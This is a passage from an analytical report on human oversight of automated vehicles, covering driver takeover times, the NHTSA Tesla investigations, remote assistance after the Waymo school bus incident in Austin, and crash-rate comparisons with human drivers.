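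A car designed around the average would be dangerous, because many drivers need longer to take over. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds and old drivers took 4.33 seconds, with standard deviations of about 1.8 seconds in both groups. An older driver one standard deviation slower than average would need over 6 seconds, during which a car on the motorway would travel about 170 metres.

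The published averages may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues note that studies sometimes left out people who never reacted, and that many participants practised the same takeover repeatedly. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes depend on rare, extremely slow responses, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep.

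Drivers have taken over faster in real cars. Liang and colleagues discuss records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers employed to watch the road, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a phone would respond.

Earlier reviews summarized by Zhang and colleagues suggested that less than 7 seconds was too little time for a fully distracted driver to take over, and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. To give the driver 10 seconds at 100 km/h, the car must recognize the van as a problem from about 280 metres away. That may be impossible in fog or just after a bend, regardless of how the alarm sounds.

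A very long budget can also cause problems, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm if they can't yet see anything wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer. This could help the person with the phone if the car detects the van early enough to give them extra time.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

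Drivers who take over quickly don't always do so safely. Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, but they cite studies in which drivers under pressure responded quickly by braking or steering dangerously hard. Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and less steady lane keeping. Urgency probably explains part of this, since drivers react both faster and more roughly in an emergency.

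Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied what happens on real roads after a driver takes over. They collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 driver assistance. They removed clips involving turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and kept 6,206 takeovers that they had checked by hand.

The researchers measured danger by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision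 reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving.

This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, a driver behind a vehicle at constant speed can avoid a collision by braking at just over 10² / (2 × 30) ≈ 1.7 m/s². But the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes harder than 10² / 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² will therefore avoid a collision, even though the time to collision falls at first. Wang and Zhou also can't tell what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

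Their results show why engineers should keep measuring after the driver first touches the brake. The estimated median time until a closing conflict ended was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds. Wang and Zhou suggest that the car keep checking the gap after it hands over control, in case the driver's braking isn't enough.

They also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings don't show which component was responsible, but a warning based on the same data might have come late or not at all, leaving the driver to notice the danger without help.

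### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described why people are badly placed to take over when an automated system fails. She wrote mainly about operators in industrial plants. She argued that designers automate what they can because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

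The operator also gets little practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, yet operators usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal to handle. Operators who control a plant by hand build up a picture of its current state. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this picture, but someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. The driver with the phone has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they don't know whether a car has just moved up beside them.

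Watching the system is no easier. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when it hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. People also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time, so the software becomes harder to supervise as its driving improves.

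Drivers have some advantages over operators of industrial plants. A road is more eventful than a row of steady dials, and most people still drive by hand some of the time. A driver can also see that the car is heading for a van without checking the network's calculations. Bainbridge allowed for this kind of supervision, in which a person judges only whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. It works less well for a mistake that looks normal until the last moment, such as failing to brake for a red light.

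Bainbridge argued that if a person must supervise the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An end-to-end driving network meets neither condition. Written reasons might let the person follow its methods, but only if they describe what actually produced the car's path.

Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the system. High automation (Level 4) follows this advice because the car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. Level 2 depends on the kind of human supervision that she thought people couldn't sustain.

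Evidence from driving supports the same conclusion. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement*, cite preliminary crash data suggesting that drivers who use Level 2 systems may disengage from the driving task more often. The Tempe crash is an extreme example, since watching the road was the operator's job. The largest body of evidence on inattentive drivers comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot.

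### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. According to The Washington Times (2024), it reviewed 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* describes three groups that remained after the agency's analysis:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
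- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.
- In 145, the car left the road because of poor traction.

The first group makes up 45% of the total. NHTSA also identified at least 13 crashes in which one or more people died.

The agency's main conclusion was that the car did too little to keep drivers engaged, given what Autopilot allowed them to do. It could reach this conclusion without explaining why a network had missed an obstacle. The mismatch left what the agency called a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected from the system and what it could do.

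In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with Autopilot, about two million cars. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. The remedy was a software update meant to keep drivers more engaged and reduce mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about which functions are switched on.

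NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 because of the recall and opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Carrier Management reported that the agency was concerned about crashes in updated cars and the results of its own preliminary tests. In May, NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether drivers watch the road more than they did before, which the inquiry has to establish.

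The advantage of monitoring the driver rather than the software is that the car can respond to inattention before anything happens, without having to detect that its network is wrong. This would cover the confident mistakes that statistical monitors miss. But a car can measure only signs of attention, such as where the driver's eyes point or whether a hand is on the wheel. Bainbridge described the same weakness in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, where people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

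### The inquiry into Full Self-Driving

Investigators have since looked more closely at what the software does. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua news agency report, describes two investigations of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million cars for traffic violations such as running red lights.

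The second inquiry began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reported crashes, a car using the system entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The inquiry is a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA may seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. In September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation.

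A supervising driver is supposed to stop the car at a red light even if the software doesn't. But if the car has stopped correctly at hundreds of lights, the driver may expect it to stop at the next one and realize too late that it won't. If this leads to a crash, investigators have to consider both the software's error and the time the driver had to correct it.

The driver's actions can also rule out the software as the cause. In July 2026 federal investigators reported that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a house and killed a woman had fully pressed the accelerator. This suggested that the self-driving software was not at fault, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). As in the Benavides case, the pedal record gave investigators information that no explanation of the network could have supplied.

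### Predicting takeovers in real driving

If a car could predict that its driver was about to take over, it might prepare the brakes or make the change of control smoother. Two 2026 studies from the University of South Florida tested how well such predictions work on real roads. Both used recordings from Level 2 cars, in which drivers usually take over on their own initiative.

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the road, the driver and the car's signals. They tested their models on 162 hours of driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. Each model received five seconds of data and predicted whether the driver would switch off any of the assistance within the next three seconds.

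The other study, Wang and Zhou's November paper, covers only situations in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. A statistical model estimated how likely the assistance was to switch off in each quarter of a second.

| | *BATON*, detection | *BATON*, anticipation | November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model receives the driver's pedal and steering inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Takeovers caught | 28% | At most 2% | 33% (102 of 308) |
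| False alarms | One per hour of driving | One per hour of driving | 2.3% of 1,268 comparison episodes |
| Median warning before the assistance switched off | 3.0 seconds, the maximum possible | 2.25 seconds, from about two takeovers | 1.0 second |

The 28% overstates how well the model can anticipate takeovers. The model could see the driver braking or steering, so it was mostly recognizing takeovers that had already begun. In the anticipation test, the researchers removed the driver's inputs and used only data from at least one second before the driver acted. The best model then caught about two of 92 takeovers. Giving the models up to a minute of earlier data hardly helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings contain little information about what the driver is about to do, and suggest adding measurements such as gaze or heart activity.

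The November model did not receive the driver's inputs either, but its task was easier than the one in the anticipation test. A driver has an obvious reason to act when the car is rapidly approaching another vehicle. The driver could also have begun braking before the alarm, which would have changed the car's motion. The alarm came at least one second early for only 61 of the 308 takeovers (20%).

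The false-alarm figures aren't comparable because *BATON* counts false alarms per hour, while the November study counts the share of selected episodes without a takeover that triggered one. Wang and Zhou set a target of 2% and got 2.3%, but they point out that only continuous driving could show how many false alarms a driver would hear per hour. Takeovers were also much more common in their sample than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of alarms would be false on the road.

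One part of the November model is easy to explain. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula for how drivers brake after taking over, then used it to simulate what a human would have done during the previous second. A takeover became more likely if the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the simulated human would have allowed. A car could express this as "approaching faster than most drivers would". However, this comparison only slightly improved how well the model ranked moments by risk, from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

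Neither study predicts whether the software is wrong. In Wang and Zhou's full collection, 60% of the clips showed a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a light or sign, many of which the driver had probably planned. A driver may also fail to take over when the software makes a mistake, and a model trained to imitate drivers' decisions would then learn that nothing was wrong.

### Do explanations help the people in the car?

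An explanation can affect at least three things: how much the driver trusts the car, how well the driver understands what the car is doing, and how well the driver drives. Researchers need to measure these separately, because a driver can trust a car without understanding it, or understand a danger without responding to it in time.

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) reports the best-known experiment. Participants drove a simulator that sometimes braked automatically, and a voice announced the braking in advance. Some participants heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

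Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so a carmaker that chose its messages based on customers' preferences would have rejected the safest option.

The message "Obstacle ahead" helps because it directs the driver's attention to something on the road. It doesn't explain how a network reached its decision, but drivers don't need to know that to avoid the obstacle. The researchers controlled both the messages and the events, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a learned model gives a false reason.

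In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), 39 people rode in a driving simulator and heard vague or specific spoken explanations, depending on the trip. Both kinds made passengers feel safer and less anxious to a similar degree, but only the specific explanations affected how much they wanted to take control. The passengers weren't driving, so the experiment can't show whether they would have taken over at the right moments.

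A later paper from the same group, *A Transparency Paradox?*, reports that passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed errors in the car's perception. A passenger has good reason to worry if the car says it is stopping for a cyclist and there is no cyclist. An explanation that hides the error might keep the passenger calmer without making the car any safer.

Trust can also depend more on the car's explanations than on its driving. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman et al., 2025), 232 people watched simulated drives with correct or incorrect explanations. The car drove identically, but participants who received incorrect explanations rated its driving ability lower and were less comfortable relying on it. It seems just as possible that a vision-language-action model that writes convincing explanations could gain more trust than its driving deserves, especially if the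 explanations have little influence on its path.

More information doesn't necessarily make a takeover faster, either. Zhang and colleagues found that alarms that showed where the hazard was did not clearly shorten average takeover time. They add that such alarms could still improve the quality of the response, for example by helping the driver look in the right direction. The alert "van stopped ahead" might save the driver with the phone a needless glance at the dashboard, but they would still have to put down the phone and check the next lane.

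Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire about trust whether an explanation leads drivers to step in when they should or when they shouldn't. A more useful experiment for safety would include some drives in which the software makes a mistake and others in which it drives correctly but unusually, and count how often the explanation leads drivers to step in on each kind of drive.

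## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so if its software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who may be in another country. SAE International calls this remote assistance and defines it as information or advice that a remote human gives to a driverless vehicle. The automated driving system still controls the car while the person answers.

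In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. Their replies describe the process in some detail.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a delivery van blocks a driverless car's lane, and the software can't tell whether the van is about to move. Procedures differ between companies, but they roughly follow these steps:

1. The software recognizes that it is unsure. It may stop the car or keep driving cautiously while it waits for an answer.
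2. The car sends a request with images of the scene and sometimes a plan, such as passing the van on the left.
3. A person looks at the scene and answers. They may confirm a fact, approve the plan or suggest another path.
4. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect at that moment, and can follow, delay or reject it.
5. The company records the exchange, and the person becomes available to help another car.

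Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. In an example of the fourth step from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo says its software sometimes sends a request for help even when it could confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The remote assistant is therefore a human in the loop, in the strict sense, only when the car waits for the answer.

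One advantage of a request over a heat map is that the person learns in plain words what the software is uncertain about. But the software first has to detect that it is uncertain, as with the foggy speed-limit sign.

### Remote driving and the safe stop

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, accelerates and brakes, so any delay in the connection matters much more. If the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, a command to brake reaches the car at least half a second after the camera recorded the hazard, plus the person's reaction time. In that half second, a car covers about 2 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h) and nearly 7 metres at 30 mph.

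Most of the seven companies say their assistants can't drive the vehicles, but Tesla allows it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool that comes close to it. A specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training.

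If the connection fails or nobody answers, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway, for example. Motional's car would stay where it had safely stopped, and the company might send staff to it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry, objects that this fallback assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. Waymo's tool suggests that the company has prepared for cars that can't. Even when a stopped car's passengers are safe, the car can be in other people's way. In an interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, complained about self-driving cars that obstruct emergency crews, pointing out that the crews don't bring extra people to drive the cars away.

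### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how a remote human can turn the software's correct decision into a wrong one. The facts below come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and the two stop arms on the driver's side were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no barrier between directions. It was daylight and the weather was clear. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying these signals.

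A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching from the opposite direction, in the left through-lane. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

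The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent who answers "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the picture shows no signals. The software can't distinguish these meanings, and neither can an investigator who has only the logged word. The agent might also have pressed the wrong button.

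The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. It could have been live video or a still image, and the stop arms may have been large and clear or only a few pixels wide. A still image could also have been taken between flashes, when the bus's lights were dark. The NTSB's account also leaves out how long the agent took, whether "not sure" was a possible answer, and whether the agent knew that the car would drive on after a "No". Four vehicles passed the bus before the agent answered, and an agent who saw them might reasonably have assumed that the bus's signals were off.

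Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The agent worked in Michigan, and the licensing concern is about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The prompt was also about what was in the picture, not what Texas law required. The bus was displaying its signals when the car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car left, so an image delayed by a second or two should have shown much the same scene.

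The NTSB's account, dated 3 March 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency is also looking at similar cases, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes NHTSA's later query into whether the remedy worked.

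### Why the power to reject advice did not help

All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The examples in their letters mostly concern physical hazards. Motional's software won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, and Waymo's is designed to refuse *path* suggestions that are unsafe in current conditions.

The software asked the agent in Austin about the signals because it was uncertain, and the agent supplied that information rather than suggesting a path. If the software then treated the signals as off, nothing remained to stop the car, because its lane was apparently clear and an obstacle check can't detect that a clear lane is illegal to use.

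The software could still have given weight to its own evidence. Let p be its estimate, before asking, of the probability that the signals are active, and let e be the share of such questions that agents get wrong in either direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is:

p·e / [p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

With invented values of 70% for p and 5% for e, this comes to about 11%. If the software was initially 95% sure, the car would have a 50% chance of driving past children who were boarding. With the software still 95% sure, the risk would be about 16% even if agents made mistakes only 1% of the time. The NTSB has not reported how confident Waymo's software was or how it combined the agent's answer with its own evidence.

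A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait for perhaps a minute at a stop signal that isn't there, but a wrong "No" may lead it to hit a child. The car had already stopped, which was safe and legally required, so it would have made sense to demand stronger evidence for leaving than for staying. Waymo could ask a second agent to confirm every "No". In the example with values of 95% and 5%, two independent "No" answers would reduce the risk from 50% to 5%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because both agents would see the same images.

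Changing the question put to the remote agent might also help. German law has the vehicle propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, so the supervisor knows what they are approving. An agent asked to approve "pass the stopped school bus" might have looked more carefully than one asked to classify a picture.

The agent is an obvious person to blame because they gave a false answer. But other people wrote the prompt, chose the images and decided what the car would do after a "No", and the agent probably had little influence over those choices. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes this risk of blaming a person who had little control.

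Remote assistance can be much more useful after a crash. In another investigation, the NTSB describes a Waymo car that hit a student on 24th Street in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent had time to judge the situation and could take action that the driving software could not.

### The Senate inquiry into seven companies

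Markey's office collected the companies' answers into the report mentioned above. The table combines the delays from that report with information from the companies' letters. The companies reported all the figures themselves.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where the assistants work | Direct remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 (worst case 500) | Michigan | No |
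| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 to the car | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | No |

The delays aren't strictly comparable. Waymo, for instance, reports medians, while May Mobility gives a typical range. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*.

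The report probably overstates the importance of these milliseconds. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent takes to look at the scene and respond. If that means five seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph would cover 67 metres before the answer arrived. The extra delay from an overseas centre, 0.2 seconds for the round trip, accounts for less than 3 of those metres. For the same reason, Waymo's comparison of its connection to the blink of an eye is a poor guide to how quickly a car gets help. Waymo points out that assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions, which the software must do alone.

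The senator also objects to Waymo's licensing policy. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driver's licence, not a US one. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves complex emergencies to a team in the United States. The companies require a US licence for all other assistants, except a few at Motional who can't get a licence because of a physical disability.

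None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars receive human help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that such numbers could mislead because companies don't measure them in the same way. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but more recently only about 6%. This shows that the kind of help changed, but the total could have gone up or down.

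The companies' objection has some merit, because the number of requests would exaggerate Waymo's dependence on people if its software resolves most of them itself. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem, and the companies didn't disclose it either.

In the report, a critic of the industry argues for legislation and describes overseas assistance as "risky" without evidence that overseas agents make more mistakes. But the companies have commercial reasons to make human help seem unimportant. Waymo cites a 2025 audit in which TÜV SÜD, a certification company, confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry consortium's guidance. The audit examined training and daily operations, but Waymo's letter gives no error rate from it.

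### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo says the agents only give advice and don't continuously monitor any car. The staffing is consistent with this, since one person couldn't properly watch 43 cars.

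Having only seventy remote agents on duty at a time doesn't show that Waymo's cars rarely need help. Around the clock, seventy agents work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars complete over 400,000 rides in that time. This leaves up to 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride. If each request took 20 seconds, agents working without a pause could answer about five per ride. The real number is presumably much lower, but Waymo withholds the figures needed to show how much lower.

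A small pool of agents could also be a weakness if many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 300 cars request help at the same moment. If all 70 agents were free and each request took 20 seconds, the last cars would wait 80 seconds before anyone looked at their images. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service or bring in more staff if necessary.

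### What an assistant can notice in a few seconds

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is around them and what is likely to happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone has poor situation awareness but has at least been in the car. A remote assistant joins a scene they have never seen, without knowing how the car has been moving, and may leave within seconds. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in plant operators who had to take over suddenly.

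Remote assistants who only answer requests avoid another of Bainbridge's problems, the difficulty of staying alert in front of a display that hardly changes. But they may still start answering out of habit. If nearly all the buses that trigger a question are parked with their lights off, an assistant may come to expect "No" and look less carefully.

Time pressure could make this worse. Waymo assesses agents on both correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification immediately after a mistake until they have retrained. Agents therefore have reason to be both careful and quick, and the letter doesn't explain how Waymo balances the two.

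Workload also depends on the shift. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days in a row. May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The letters don't include measurements of how tired the assistants get or how many more mistakes they make late in a shift.

A company could test its remote assistants fairly easily. Waymo already trains agents with playback of real events, for which it often knows the right answer. It could show many agents the Austin scene, either as a still image or as ten seconds of video, and count the mistakes in each group. It could also test whether splitting the prompt into two questions affects the number of mistakes. These error counts would be a better indicator of the safety of remote assistance than the connection delay is.

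### Cars without a steering wheel

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that they comply with all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had reached that conclusion, including whether it had treated some standards as inapplicable. The agency estimates the inquiry covers about 1,000 cars.

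Passengers aren't supposed to drive any driverless taxi, but a police officer or company employee can get in and move one that has a steering wheel. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so if its software can't continue, the main human fallback is a remote operator. This makes Tesla's direct remote control, which works at up to 10 mph, more important. It requires a working connection and, according to Tesla, the driving software must grant access. If the software itself has failed, staff may have to come and remove the car.

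Remote help is no use in an emergency that develops within a second or two, because the assistant would still be reading the request when the car reached the pedestrian. A car without manual controls then relies entirely on its software, so removing the steering wheel makes it more important that the software can recognize danger and stop without help.

### Proposed rules in the United States

Federal regulators are removing some requirements for manual controls. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a June 2026 proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Morrison told Claims Journal that federal standards don't require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly. NHTSA also plans tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road and hopes to finalize them before President Trump's term ends. The tests could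 reduce the need for remote assistance, but they don't regulate the people who provide it.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office has also promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for assistants' location, qualifications and connection delays.

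States and cities have gone further. California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the law as setting new emergency response requirements. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), local authorities will be able to impose fines of up to $10,000 if a driverless car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) summarizes the March version of the bill, which also set requirements for remote assistants, local technicians and manual override systems.

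*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised Washington, DC bill from November 2026 would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, require a driver's licence and set the number of operators per car. Such a ratio could keep cars from waiting long for an answer.

Rules on location, licences and delays would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was in the United States and the signals stayed on throughout. Reporting requirements could be more useful if they covered how often assistants give wrong answers and how often the software follows those answers.

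## Fleet statistics for engineers and regulators

Engineers and regulators have weeks to judge a fleet, so they can let the cars drive millions of miles, count the crashes and compare the crash rate with that of human drivers. This method is far too slow for a driver or a remote assistant. Engineers and regulators can use it without understanding the neural network, as long as they have accurate records of the crashes and miles.

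### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that US insurers fund. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

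Raw crash counts for self-driving cars and human drivers aren't comparable, because companies report much smaller crashes than people do. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

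Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. The result depends heavily on this judgment. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, the company's crash rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

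They also had to compare driving on similar roads. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in those years, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. The remaining roads may still differ. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit.

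The benchmark was average human driving, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act aims for the higher standard of a careful and competent driver, and a fleet could beat the average without meeting that standard. Fleets can also be compared with people driving modern cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the choice between these two benchmarks made little difference.

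Finally, chance has a larger effect on crash rates based on few crashes. The IIHS study gives a 95% confidence interval for each ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate. With N Waymo crashes, the interval runs from about the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√N) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. That factor is 1.28 for 64 crashes and 3.1 for three.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
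|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is clear, but the result for cyclists is consistent with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. The results also vary by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and about the same in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

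The injury figure makes Waymo look better than it should because 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody on board to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect in a sample of 167 driverless crashes from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Having fewer people at risk is arguably a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

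### Waymo's own study and its critics

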